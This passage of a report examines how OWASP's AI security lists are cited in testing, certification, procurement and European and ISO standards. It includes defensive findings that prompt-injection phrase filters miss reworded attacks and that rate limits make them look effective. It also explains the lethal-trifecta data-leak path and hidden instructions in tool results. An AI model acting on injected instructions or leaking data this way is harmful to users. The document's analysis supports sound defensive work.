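| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM06 Excessive Agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The phrase filter appeared to stop all prompt injection on the smaller set of prompts, but when Maiorano sent it a larger set, it blocked only four of 20 injection attacks. It blocked five of 100 versions reworded by a language model. Depending on the test it cited, a vendor with this filter could have honestly reported either complete protection or almost none.

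The usage limits also look more effective than they are. They removed the injection findings because the scanner sent requests faster than the application allowed, so the application refused many of them without checking their content. In an early run with the larger set, the dummy with usage limits seemed to block 98% to 100% of the attacks. When Maiorano slowed the requests down, it blocked none, so an attacker who waited a second between messages would have got through.

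Even the zero for Excessive Agency is narrow, because the probes checked only whether a stranger could open the application's list of tools without logging in. Requiring a login fixes that, but a logged-in agent may still have far more power than it needs.

Maiorano left out the other five entries because the dummies had nothing to test them on. The dummies also contained no language model, and the prompt sets were small, so the rates should not be applied to real products. But the comparison is good evidence that which prompts are sent, and even how fast, can determine whether a product appears to cover an entry.

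Commercial laboratories are starting to test filters as well. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (March 2026) sets out a plan for testing AI firewalls. Its 32 scenarios cover input, output and retrieved documents, and are mapped to the LLM Top 10. SecureIQLab says no vendor commissioned the method. Common scenarios should make products easier to compare if buyers look at the detection rates. Maddison's *Independent tests reveal F5 provides strong protection*, a marketing piece for the security vendor F5, cites the laboratory's tests, but "strong" does not correspond to any particular detection rate.

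### What renumbering does to a claim

LLM06 means Sensitive Information Disclosure in the 2023 edition, Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition. A report that lists "LLM06: passed" without a year could therefore refer to leaks, permissions or costs.

Advice that refers to a risk by its number can be wrong under another edition's numbering. SecureLayer7, a security testing company, writes that a read-only assistant with no tools "rarely needs LLM06 testing". That is right for the 2025 edition, which the company cites, because LLM06 there covers harmful actions that such an assistant can't take. A reader using the 2026 numbers would skip the tests for runaway costs, which can affect any assistant that strangers can message, and one using the 2023 numbers would skip the tests for data leaks.

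Several vendors were slow to update their pages. In September 2026, a month after the new edition came out, Promptfoo's guide still called the 2025 list "current". The page of CrowdStrike, a large security company, still presented version 1.1, from October 2023, and invited teams to map its contents to their own risk registers. A team that did so would have recorded two entries, Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft, that OWASP had dropped or merged in 2024.

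Trend Micro, a sponsor of the GenAI Security Project, presents the list in *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* as the 2025 edition but puts several 2023 headings over the newer descriptions. Under "Insecure Plugin Design", for example, it describes weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, so a developer given only the heading would look at the wrong part of the system.

An up-to-date page can also misnumber entries. Cyber Security News's report on the 2026 edition lists Unbounded Consumption as LLM10, its number in the 2025 edition.

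Software makes the problem harder to notice. A garak user selects injection tests with the tag "owasp:llm01", which has no year. That tag is unambiguous because prompt injection has always been first, but "llm06" would not be. If developers retag the probes for a new edition, the same command runs different tests, and if they don't, the reports use old numbers. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, from the documentation for the agent-testing tool ZIRAN, explains how to block a release unless the tests have covered LLM01, LLM06 and LLM07. A team that set this rule under one edition and read the results under another could release software without the tests it believed it had required.

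OWASP's notation partly prevents confusion between editions, because "LLM06:2025" refers to only one risk. Respan advises recording the edition with every finding. Including the risk's name as well would help readers who don't have the old list to hand.

### What vendors and users gain from common names

With a shared list, vendors don't have to persuade each customer that a risk exists. Praxen's *OWASP Gen AI Security* explains that the tool labels its findings with OWASP's names so that they arrive in "language your security team already speaks". Having helped write the list is also a selling point. Cisco maps the risks its AI Defense product addresses to standards it says it "helped co-develop", including the LLM Top 10. Covering many frameworks is another selling point, and Promptfoo has presets for NIST's risk framework, the EU AI Act and European data protection law as well as OWASP's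 lists.

Users benefit as well. CrowdStrike reasonably argues that developers, security engineers and compliance staff need shared terms because each controls a different part of the system. If a testing tool and an outside consultant both report Excessive Agency, the company can see that they may have found the same fault. It can also see that neither looked at the supply chain. Without common names, the company would first have to work out what each supplier meant by its own labels.

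These benefits require agreement on the names but not on the tests, so a buyer may mistake a shared name for a shared measurement. Vendors could prevent much of this confusion by reporting a few more facts. An invented example might read: "For LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection, we hid 400 instructions in emails and web pages and tried each five times. The assistant obeyed 22 of them at least once. We did not test images or audio." A buyer could repeat that test on a competing product and compare the results. Claims of "ten out of ten" may be more common in marketing because a report like this would require vendors to disclose successful attacks.

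## How auditors and buyers use the lists

Vendors don't need anyone's permission to claim that they cover all ten risks, so buyers need a way to check the claim. They can rely on an auditor, who examines a company against a set of requirements and issues a report or certificate, or they can question the vendor before signing a contract. Auditors and buyers both use OWASP's AI lists, but mostly as a source of ideas for requirements they write themselves.

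Citations of a list differ greatly in strength. The weakest use is background reading, where an author names the list as inspiration or for further study. In a mapping, the author matches the list's entries to their own requirements or advice. A suggested test is an offer or recommendation to check a product against the entries. A certification scheme can turn that into a required test, as the payment card industry in effect did with the web list in 2008. Under a contract condition, a supplier whose product fails the test has broken the contract. None of the six documents compared below that cite the AI lists makes a list a required test or a contract condition.

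### HITRUST's AI certificate

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies companies' information security, also offers a certificate for AI systems. A company can get this certificate only together with an ordinary HITRUST assessment, and the certificate lasts one or two years depending on the type of assessment. The AI part has up to 44 requirements, which address 13 threats.

HITRUST had to decide who could apply for its certificate, because a list of risks does not cover eligibility. A software company that connects its product to OpenAI's GPT-4o can get the certificate, but a jobs website whose staff manually upload applicants' CVs to another company's chatbot cannot, because the chatbot is not part of the website's system.

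The specification includes praise for OWASP, NIST and ISO, but HITRUST argues that the industry is "not lacking in AI standards" and instead lacks a reliable way to check whether companies have put them into practice. HITRUST has an interest in saying this because it sells such checks, but the LLM Top 10 does leave out a way to check whether companies have followed it.

A table in HITRUST's *AI security requirements* lists 21 sources that HITRUST analysed for defences, including texts from NIST, ISO, the US National Security Agency and Google. As of version 11.4.0, HITRUST had built only three into its framework, all from OWASP: version 1.1 of the LLM Top 10, a similar list on machine learning, and the AI Exchange. It was still considering ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. HITRUST does not explain the choice. One likely reason is that OWASP writes about attacks and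 technical defences, which the certificate covers, while ISO/IEC 42001 is mostly about how an organisation runs its AI work.

Each requirement in HITRUST's scheme has a section headed "Discussed in which authoritative AI security sources?", which lists other places where the idea appears, such as "LLM08: Excessive agency > Prevention and mitigation strategies > Bullet #1". The assessor checks the company against HITRUST's own wording, so a company could earn the certificate without having read OWASP's list.

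The certificate also does not cover everything OWASP recommends. HITRUST says it did not try to cover its sources completely, and it left out advice on general computer security, which the ordinary assessment already handles. HITRUST also went beyond the lists. Its requirement to back up models, training data and settings cites only a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

Like the project, HITRUST treats misinformation as a security risk, a view Harang disputed. It lists false answers as "confabulation" among its 13 threats and classes them as a failure of integrity, the part of security concerned with whether information is correct and unaltered.

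HITRUST's references lag behind the lists, but its method makes this fairly harmless. One copy of the specification cites two entries from the 2023 edition, Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft, for a requirement on who may interact with a model. Another copy also cites Unbounded Consumption, the 2025 entry into which OWASP merged Model Theft. The requirement has the same wording in both copies, so OWASP's reorganisation gave certified companies nothing new to do.

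Under the 2013 card standard, by contrast, volunteers could in principle change what merchants had to do by revising OWASP's Guide. HITRUST's approach is safer for the companies it certifies, but a new risk on OWASP's list does not change what they have to do until HITRUST writes a requirement for it.

### A mapping that found gaps, and one to advice

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), which the GenAI Security Project published on 25 May 2026, maps the standard to the Agentic Top 10 in both directions. A company working towards certification can look up which agentic risks the standard's controls address, and a developer who starts from OWASP's list can find the controls for each risk.

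The crosswalk is weak evidence that AIUC-1's auditors use the list, because OWASP published it. In the crosswalk, OWASP also identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or stronger requirements, including agent identity, containment of agents while they run, and proof of where components came from. Agent identity matters for Excessive Agency because a company can't limit what an agent may do if it can't tell which agent is acting. A buyer whose supplier holds an AIUC-1 certificate could ask the supplier about these eight areas.

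The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, has a much larger set of requirements. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), version 1.1 of the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with material for assessors and auditors. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* lists two ISO standards, NIST's AI risk framework and a German government catalogue for AI cloud services as examples of the frameworks it maps to. OWASP's lists are not among those examples.

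The LLM Top 10 is an awareness document that OWASP addresses to developers, telling them what to build. An auditor also needs to know what to look at and what to confirm. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* provides those instructions. For a control on audit policy, the steps include verifying that the company has a policy for each cloud environment it uses and confirming that audit procedures are part of its development process.

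A separate Cloud Security Alliance article, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, matches each entry on OWASP's list to the Alliance's own advice. Under Unbounded Consumption, for example, it recommends usage quotas, a way to stop runaway agents, and manual approval for expensive actions, then points to one of the Alliance's longer papers. This is also a mapping, but it links the entries to advice, which a company can't pass or fail.

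### What buyers ask

Many American universities vet suppliers with HECVAT, a free questionnaire. EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in universities, runs it with two partner organisations. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* explains that suppliers use the form to describe their security, privacy and accessibility practices. According to Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025), version 4 added AI questions that members of the university community had developed. Like OWASP's lists, HECVAT is free and written by the people who use it.

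SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4* (2025) explains that the form's AI questions are conditional, so not every supplier has to answer them. UpGuard, which sells software for managing supplier risk, says the full questionnaire has roughly 250 to 270 questions. It says the AI questions address alignment with NIST's AI risk framework and focus on training data, whether a university can keep its data out of model training, and how open the supplier is about false answers. OWASP's lists also cover training data and false answers, but that overlap doesn't show that the questions are based on them, and UpGuard names NIST as the reference.

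A supplier's answers are also only statements. If a university asks whether an assistant has limited permissions and the supplier ticks "yes", the university has a written statement it could use in a later dispute, but no test of whether the statement is true.

The security team at the University of Illinois uses the LLM Top 10 more directly, though to review software that the university's own developers write. When a developer asks for a review of code that uses a language model, the team typically starts by talking with the lead and senior programmers. The university's *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* contains the questions for that discussion, which are "inspired by the OWASP Top 10 List for Large Language Models", and links to version 1.1 of the list for more context. This is background reading, the weakest grade of citation, but it is close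 to what OWASP intended. A list of ten risks is a good agenda for a conversation, and the reviewers can follow up on the developers' answers.

Other buyers pay a company to assess their suppliers for them. PromptArmor offers to "Evaluate AI in vendors against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM", covering all ten entries for every supplier a customer has. For Sensitive Information Disclosure, it looks at the supplier's data policies and the controls on the model's output. For Prompt Injection, it identifies which of the supplier's systems are susceptible, including to instructions hidden in connected data. A customer should ask which findings come from attacking the product and which come from reading the supplier's documents, because a supplier with excellent policies can still have a vulnerable product.

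LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, has turned the 2025 edition into a set of pass-or-fail evaluations. Its version keeps OWASP's ten risks and attaches 40 controls to them. LatticeFlow says it adjusted the controls after looking at what vendors do, to reflect "what is practically enforceable". This makes the evaluations realistic, but it also ties the passing standard to current practice, which is weak against prompt injection.

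| Strength of citation | Documents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Background reading | University of Illinois | 1 |
| Mapping | HITRUST; OWASP's crosswalk to AIUC-1; Cloud Security Alliance's article | 3 |
| Suggested test | PromptArmor; LatticeFlow | 2 |
| Required test | None | 0 |
| Contract condition | None | 0 |

Six documents are far too few to estimate how common binding uses are. None of them is a public tender or a bank's questionnaire, and most commercial contracts never become public. Public bodies have used the web list as an acceptance test, so some contracts may well use the LLM list the same way. The six documents do suggest that people who have to defend a pass or a fail don't use OWASP's text as the test. HITRUST and LatticeFlow both wrote their own controls first.

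### Excessive Agency, from the list to a question

Excessive Agency is a good entry to follow through this process because its remedy is fairly concrete. In the 2023 edition, which HITRUST cites, OWASP describes a model that can take damaging actions because it has too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy. OWASP's advice includes giving the model only the tools it needs, removing unnecessary functions from each tool, and limiting what the tools may do in other systems.

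Suppose a clinic runs an assistant that books appointments. A developer who reads the entry can see that the assistant needs to look up free times and should not be able to export the patient list. That may be enough for the developer, but an auditor also needs to know who is responsible, how often someone must check the permissions, and what evidence the clinic must provide. The table shows the steps from OWASP's description to a question a buyer could send.

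| Step | Text | What the step adds to OWASP's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the threat | HITRUST: the system acts outside the developer's intent, company policy, the law or a contract | Something to compare the action with |
| Control | HITRUST: the organisation limits the model's data and capabilities, and manages that access under its own policies | A responsible party, regular reviews and authentication |
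| Evidence | HITRUST: policies, procedures, a sample of real settings, measurements, and records of how the company handled problems | Things an assessor can ask to see |
| Buyer's question | Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*: "Which tools can an agent call?" | An answer about one particular product |

HITRUST's control draws on six pieces of OWASP's advice from four entries (Prompt Injection, Insecure Plugin Design, Excessive Agency and Model Theft), because all four recommend some form of limited access. HITRUST also cites the advice under Excessive Agency for a different control, which limits how many requests a user can send to a model. It makes sense to organise an audit by control, because an auditor who went through OWASP's entries one by one would check the same permissions several times.

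The control has four elements: limits on the data the model can reach, limits on its capabilities, a process for approving, reviewing and withdrawing access, and authentication. In one part of the assessment, the assessor calculates the percentage of these elements that the company's own measurements cover. If the clinic measures everything except whether its access reviews take place, its measurements cover three of the four elements, or 75%. OWASP's entry has no comparable way to distinguish a company that has done most of the work from one that has done none.

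HITRUST also specifies who is responsible for a control. Under many of its requirements, a company can rely partly or fully on the certificate of its cloud or AI provider. The company can't do this for the control on a model's permissions, which HITRUST makes the sole responsibility of the application provider. That is the right decision, because only the clinic or its software supplier knows which tools the booking assistant has. The model developer's certificate would contain no information about them.

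Even so, HITRUST leaves much to the assessor. Its example test for the control mostly repeats the control, with an instruction to "review the AI model". A model's permissions are normally set in the application and the systems it connects to, so an assessor who examined only the model would usually miss them. In a better test, the assessor would request a list of the assistant's tools and the account each one uses, then try an action that should fail. In the clinic's case, the assessor could log in as one patient and ask the assistant to cancel another patient's appointment.

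"Least privilege" also has no fixed meaning until somebody writes down what the assistant is for. One assessor may think a booking assistant needs to know why a patient is coming so it can reserve enough time, while another may think the patient can choose between a short and a long appointment. Both could apply HITRUST's control correctly and reach different results. Before the assessment, the clinic can prevent this disagreement by stating the assistant's tasks and the data each one requires.

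Buyers have to ask even narrower questions. Mark Beard, a consultant at the assurance company LRQA, suggests several for AI agents, including which tools an agent can call, which actions require approval, and whether a person can stop the system. These are better than "Do you address Excessive Agency?", because every supplier will answer "yes" to that. A clinic could go further and ask a supplier to list every action the assistant can take without approval from clinic staff, and to explain how they can reverse each one. A supplier can't answer that by pointing to a certificate, and a false answer would be easy to expose.

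### What "compliant" could mean

Some vendors write as though the LLM Top 10 were a standard that a product can meet. *Complying with OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and NIST AI 600-1*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that AI applications need security that "complies with standards like OWASP Top 10 LLM application risks". OWASP sets no pass criteria for the list and issues no certificate, so a supplier that calls itself compliant could mean any of several things.

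| Possible meaning | Evidence the supplier could show | How the claim could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| It considered all ten risks | A record of its decision on each | It may have decided to accept the risks |
| It followed all of OWASP's advice | A description of each measure | Some measures may not suit the product |
| The product passed a testing tool | A test report | The user may have chosen easy settings |
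| An outside firm assessed it | The firm's report and controls | Another firm might use stricter controls |

The most modest meaning of compliance is that a supplier has considered all ten risks, and this probably best fits an awareness document. It can still be useful, because a supplier that records "We accept the risk of false answers because a nurse checks every message" has given the buyer something to verify. But by this meaning, a supplier could accept all ten risks and describe itself as compliant.

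Following all the advice would be a poor goal, though it sounds much stricter. A company that rents a model from OpenAI doesn't control how OpenAI trained it, so it can't follow advice meant for whoever prepares the training data. A supplier that bought the encryption Harang criticised in the 2025 edition would have spent money to become more "compliant" without making its product safer.

A test or outside assessment based on the list uses the testing firm's own criteria. LatticeFlow has 40 controls, an average of four per risk, and another firm could reasonably write 100. A product might pass one set and fail the other without either firm making a mistake. A buyer should therefore ask for the criteria along with the result, and ask which edition of the list was used, since most entries have been renumbered.

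In a contract, the vagueness can hurt either side. Suppose a supplier promises that its assistant "complies with the OWASP LLM Top 10", and an attacker uses prompt injection to read a customer's records. The buyer will argue that a compliant product would have resisted the attack. The supplier can reply that OWASP says no fully reliable prevention exists, and that the supplier followed the recommended measures to limit the damage. A clause stating which records the assistant could reach would have left them much less to dispute.

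### The AI Security Verification Standard

OWASP addresses the lack of criteria with its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of requirements for AI systems, modelled on ASVS, the older verification standard for ordinary applications. Jim Manico founded the project and leads it with three others. Version 1.0, the stable release, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, covering subjects from training data to agent security. OWASP describes its two AI top tens as awareness documents and AISVS as the source of detailed controls against the same risks.

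Every requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for all AI applications, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make decisions with serious consequences, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most systems in regular use. Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. The clinic's booking assistant handles personal data and deals with the public, so it should meet Level 2.

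One requirement in the chapter on agents, numbered C9.4.3, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Credentials are the passwords or keys an agent uses to prove its identity, and rotating them means replacing them regularly so that a stolen key stops working. An assessor can check whether the company has a schedule and use its records to see whether the company kept to it.

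The example also shows the limits of a testable requirement. The requirement does not set an interval, so a company that replaced its keys every ten years on a defined schedule would meet it. OWASP probably left the interval open because the right one depends on the system, but a buyer who wants monthly replacement has to add that to the contract.

Prompt injection remains the hardest case. Beard notes that AISVS includes a requirement to screen the responses of connected tools for hidden instructions before the model reads them. An assessor can easily confirm that a filter is there, but confirming that it works is harder, as Palit and Woods's tests of such filters showed. To make the requirement meaningful, the assessor and the company would need to agree on a set of attacks and on how many the filter may miss.

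AISVS handles Excessive Agency better. According to Beard, its chapter on agents covers limits on how much an agent can spend or repeat, human approval for actions with a large effect, separation between tools, and a way to shut an agent down. An assessor can test each of these. For example, if an agent should stop after ten failed attempts, the assessor can make it fail repeatedly and check that it stops after the tenth.

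The project also addresses some of the problems users have with the top tens. OWASP locks each release after publication and does new work in a separate folder. It asks people to include the version when they cite a requirement, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3", because the numbers may change later. A companion wiki describes the attacks each requirement defends against, the evidence an assessor should collect, and any weaknesses in the available tools. An assessor who starts from the LLM Top 10 has to work out most of this alone.

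There is still little evidence that certification schemes have adopted AISVS. OWASP suggests using it in audits and purchasing, and Beard recommends it for both, but LRQA sells security testing, and a consultant's recommendation is not binding. The 21 sources in HITRUST's table do not include AISVS, which is unsurprising because the newest of them date from 2024. OWASP chose the Agentic Top 10 for its crosswalk to AIUC-1, although AISVS would seem easier to compare with AIUC-1 because both consist of requirements.

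Schemes and buyers may hesitate to use AISVS because assessing its 191 requirements takes far longer than discussing ten risks. A contract could still cite "AISVS 1.0, Level 2", which is as short as "OWASP LLM Top 10" and much more specific. However, ASVS has had the same advantage over the web Top 10 for years without displacing it, so AISVS may not displace the LLM Top 10 even though it is better suited to the purpose.

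### Why cite the lists anyway

OWASP's lists are free to read, and their licence allows anyone to copy and adapt them with credit, which helps small buyers without a lawyer or a security team. HITRUST prohibits others from using its framework or parts of it without its consent, so a clinic can't just paste HITRUST's control on permissions into its own questionnaire.

OWASP also revises the lists quickly. The LLM Top 10 went through three editions in about three years, while ISO normally reviews a standard every five years. An auditor who relied on a document from early 2023 would have had little to say about agents. But frequent revision complicates contracts that cite the lists. A contract that names a specific edition may still be in force after that edition is replaced, and one that names only the latest edition can change without either party's agreement.

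The best reason for buyers to base their questions on the OWASP lists is that suppliers already know them. Somebody at the supplier will recognise a term like Excessive Agency, and the buyer can compare answers from several suppliers. But a supplier that has heard the question many times will have a polished answer ready. Buyers can avoid this by asking for something specific, such as a list of the assistant's tools.

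Buyers can get most of these benefits without treating a list as a test. The clinic could write its own condition and cite OWASP as the reason. An invented clause might read: "The assistant can read and change only the appointments of the patient who is logged in. Before launch, and whenever the supplier adds a tool, the supplier will show this by trying to open another patient's record. This condition addresses Excessive Agency in the 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10." If OWASP renames or renumbers the entry the following year, the clinic and the supplier will still know what they agreed to.

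## How the guidance reached governments and formal standards

Public bodies can cite OWASP's lists, as auditors and buyers do, and standards bodies can include OWASP's text in formal standards. The LLM Top 10 has reached governments mainly through citation, and the AI Exchange mainly by contributing text to standards. An agency can cite a list within weeks, while getting text into a standard takes years, but a European standard can have legal effects that a mention in an advisory lacks.

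### Citations by public bodies

The US Department of Health and Human Services cited version 0.5 of the LLM Top 10 in its July 2023 advisory *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and the Health Sector*, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Volunteers were still changing the text, and version 1.0 did not come out until 1 August. A hospital that followed only the cited version would have relied on input validation against malicious prompts, a defence that OWASP stopped recommending within weeks.

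US intelligence services mentioned OWASP's list of ten risks in a research project on language models one day after version 1.0 appeared. They cited it only as background reading, the weakest kind of citation, which didn't require anyone to follow it. The citation is good evidence that the agencies wanted something to refer to, but not that the list was right, because nobody could have checked the ranking that quickly.

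Steve Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that he wanted regulators and standards bodies to build on the list, including for the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. John Sotiropoulos hoped for comments from NIST, the EU's cybersecurity agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. NIST and the British centre later helped review the Agentic Top 10. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, NIST and OWASP are also founding participants in MOSAIC, a forum for coordinating work on AI security standards. Commenting on a text before publication is better than citing an unfinished draft, but it does not mean that an agency has adopted the result.

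Saudi Arabia's secure coding template contains a much stronger kind of citation, but it cites the API Top 10, not either of the AI lists.

### What the AI Exchange is

Rob van der Veer started the AI Exchange in October 2022, about seven months before OWASP announced the LLM Top 10. He is chief AI officer at Software Improvement Group (SIG), which assesses software, and was lead author of an ISO/IEC standard on the life cycle of AI systems. The project was first called the AI Security and Privacy Guide and took its present name a year later. The guide had more than 300 pages in April 2026, according to OWASP's *AI Exchange* (2026), and has since grown to 384.

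OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, an earlier version of the guide's introduction, compares the Exchange with the GenAI Security Project. The comparison is the Exchange's own, but the differences it describes are real.

| | AI Exchange | GenAI Security Project |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All kinds of AI, and privacy | Generative AI |
| Form | One long text | A collection of documents |
| Revision | Continuous | Separate publications with dates |
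| Main content | Threats, and the controls against each | Ranked lists, and guides to many topics |
| Reuse | Free, without credit | Free, with credit |

The Exchange sorts attacks by whether they happen during development, through ordinary use of the model, or in some other way while the system runs. It links each threat to controls. Much of the LLM Top 10's advice on Excessive Agency appears there as two controls, "least model privilege" and "oversight".

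The Exchange uses programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" to explain data leaks through agents. An attacker needs three things: a way to put text in front of the model, a model that can reach sensitive data, and a way for the model or a connected agent to send data out. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot had all three. Unlike a ranked list, the trifecta gives developers a test, because removing any one of the three prevents the leak.

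The Exchange is less open than the group that wrote the first LLM Top 10. OWASP describes the Exchange's authors as over 70 "carefully selected experts", who apply to join and use a closed Slack channel. Anyone else can propose changes through the public repository. OWASP credits 83 contributors from 25 countries on the project's website, while EXIN, an examination company that sells a certificate based on the guide, advertises "165+" experts.

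As with the web Top 10, OWASP has been inconsistent about whether the Exchange is a standard. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* says the aim is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". In the guide, OWASP claims that the text's qualities are "effectively and informally making the AI Exchange the standard in AI security". The charter describes more accurately what the project has done.

### How the text reached the committees

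The Exchange has contributed mainly to two standards. ISO/IEC 27090, published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives organisations guidance on attacks against AI systems. The other, prEN 18282, is a draft European standard on the security of AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing it together at the European Commission's request.

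The European text, prEN 18282, could have much more legal force than ISO/IEC 27090. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities initially assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following ISO/IEC 27090 gives a company no such presumption. The EU had not cited prEN 18282 when the draft came out in May 2026.

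Van der Veer at first brought OWASP's material to the European working group as a representative of the Netherlands. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, van der Veer (2024) told OWASP's board that the project's involvement had "depended completely" on him. Some participants had not taken OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards organisation. OWASP therefore applied in January 2024 to become a liaison organisation, an outside body that CEN-CENELEC admits to its working groups. According to van der Veer, the European countries voted on the request and approved it after six weeks.

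Liaison status costs OWASP about $700 a year for each working group. In return, OWASP can read the group's documents, contribute text and attend meetings. Van der Veer did not list a vote among these rights. OWASP mostly gained standing. Van der Veer expected committee members to stop seeing the material as something "Rob and his team" had prepared.

He later became co-editor of the European standard as well, and OWASP says the EU member states elected him. He founded the project that supplied text for the standard he now helps edit, and he also represents OWASP in the committee. This helps in practice, because an editor who knows why a sentence is there can explain it to people who object. But it also makes him and his project the main source for claims about how much of the text the committees used.

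The board recognised that it relied heavily on one person. In July 2024 it decided to set up a project to coordinate OWASP's links with standards organisations. Van der Veer asked to stay out of it so that he could keep working on the AI texts, and recommended two other volunteers. OWASP now also has a working group that liaises with ISO.

### How much of it the committees used

In the earlier introduction, OWASP claimed to have contributed 50 pages to the European standard and 70 to ISO/IEC 27090. By April 2026, it claimed 70 pages for each. EXIN puts the European contribution at "40+" pages.

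The ISO/IEC (2025) draft of 27090 has 46 pages, and the European draft has 57, according to DIN (2026), the German standards institute. Neither can contain 70 pages of OWASP's text unless the pages differ greatly in size. The figure makes sense only as the amount OWASP submitted, and the committees must have cut or condensed much of it. OWASP's *AI Exchange* now says on its website that the guide "shaped" both standards, a claim that is more plausible but harder to check.

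The European draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), offers little evidence of whether it drew on OWASP's work. Its foreword names the working group that prepared the text but not OWASP. Its definitions of data poisoning and model theft come from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, with small changes, so the two standards share material. The missing credit does not show that OWASP's material went unused, because OWASP's AI Exchange gives up its copyright and lets anyone use the text without attribution. This made it easy for committees to adopt the material without recording what they took.

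The subjects also overlap. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide by an independent consultancy, lists data poisoning, evasion (inputs made to cause a wrong result), model theft, prompt injection and output injection among the threats in the international standard. The Exchange covers all of these, but so does most AI security research, so the overlap would probably exist even if OWASP had contributed nothing. A passage-by-passage comparison of the standards with dated versions of the Exchange would be much better evidence of OWASP's contribution.

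The European draft's chapter on security measures follows the order of threats in Article 15(5) of the AI Act, starting with data poisoning. The draft's section on threats to generative models takes up about a page, although prompt injection has been first in every edition of the LLM Top 10. A company with a customer service chatbot would find more about prompt injection, its main problem, in OWASP's free documents.

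Some claims made for the Exchange are too strong. EXIN writes that the Exchange contributed pages "to the EU AI Act", but the EU's legislators wrote the Act, and OWASP's pages went to a standard that supports it. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told the board in February 2025 that the working group had approved the European security standard and that a consultation would end on 7 March. He proposed a press release for that month. The formal enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and comment, did not begin until May 2026, so the consultation he described was probably an earlier round on an unfinished draft.

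### What the ballots add, and how long they take

The table shows the main steps for both standards. DIN has two records for the start of the European project, dated 2 October and 5 November 2024. Van der Veer was already discussing the work with OWASP's board that May.

| Step | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project | 2022 | Autumn 2024 |
| Vote on the committee draft | Closed 21 March 2024 | |
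| Vote by national bodies | Closed 10 July 2025 | Enquiry from May to July 2026 |
| Final draft | 12 March 2026 | |
| Publication | 14 October 2026 | Planned for 12 January 2027 |

The international standard took about four years, during which OWASP published the Agentic Top 10 and all three editions of the LLM Top 10. The consultancy ISO27001security, in *AI security standard 27090*, puts the usual time for an ISO standard at "about 3+ years" and complains that the field had changed a great deal since 2022.

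The formal standards process gives people outside the drafting group a formal chance to object. National bodies from 34 countries belong to CEN-CENELEC, and each could collect comments on the European draft in its own country. OWASP also asks the public for comments, but it can publish without any outside body's agreement.

The scope of ISO/IEC 27090 changed while national bodies were reviewing it. The committee draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) covered "security threats and failures" in AI systems, while the draft for the July 2025 ballot (ISO/IEC, 2025) covered "security threats and compromises specific to" them. The public records do not give the reason for the change. The new wording excludes a model's ordinary mistakes, so an organisation worried about false answers will need other guidance. The LLM Top 10's volunteers have argued since 2023 about whether such mistakes belong in a security document.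 ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely disregarding design flaws, bugs and accidents, as well as threats from a company's own staff.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have cut part of their review to save time. The AI Act's standards are late, and CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes a session at which the European Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" texts. The security draft should have gone to enquiry by August 2025 but arrived more than eight months late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows a standard to skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive. The committee then addresses the enquiry comments in the next version.

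The security standard may not take this shortcut, since a CEN-CENELEC project record in Lithuania still lists a formal vote as the last stage. If it does, the first published version will be much the same as the draft of May 2026, and a serious mistake that a national expert found in June would remain until the second version. Formal review would then lose much of its advantage over OWASP's faster method. OWASP, by contrast, corrected its advice on input validation before it published version 1.0.

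OWASP credits 17 people with reviewing the European standard in the summer of 2026, and their comments could face the same delay. According to its website, nine of them are based in the United States and five in EU countries. CEN-CENELEC's members are European national bodies, so the liaison lets American engineers comment on the standard, which they could not do through a national body of their own.

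The Exchange may also give companies a way to influence standards. OWASP tells potential sponsors of the project that they can "participate in the development of global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations". One of the 17 reviewers works for Straiker, a security company that is the project's gold sponsor. Most of the others have no visible connection to a sponsor, so payment does not seem to be required to take part. But the offer makes it harder for OWASP to present the contribution as solely volunteer work, and the project could avoid this problem by removing that line.

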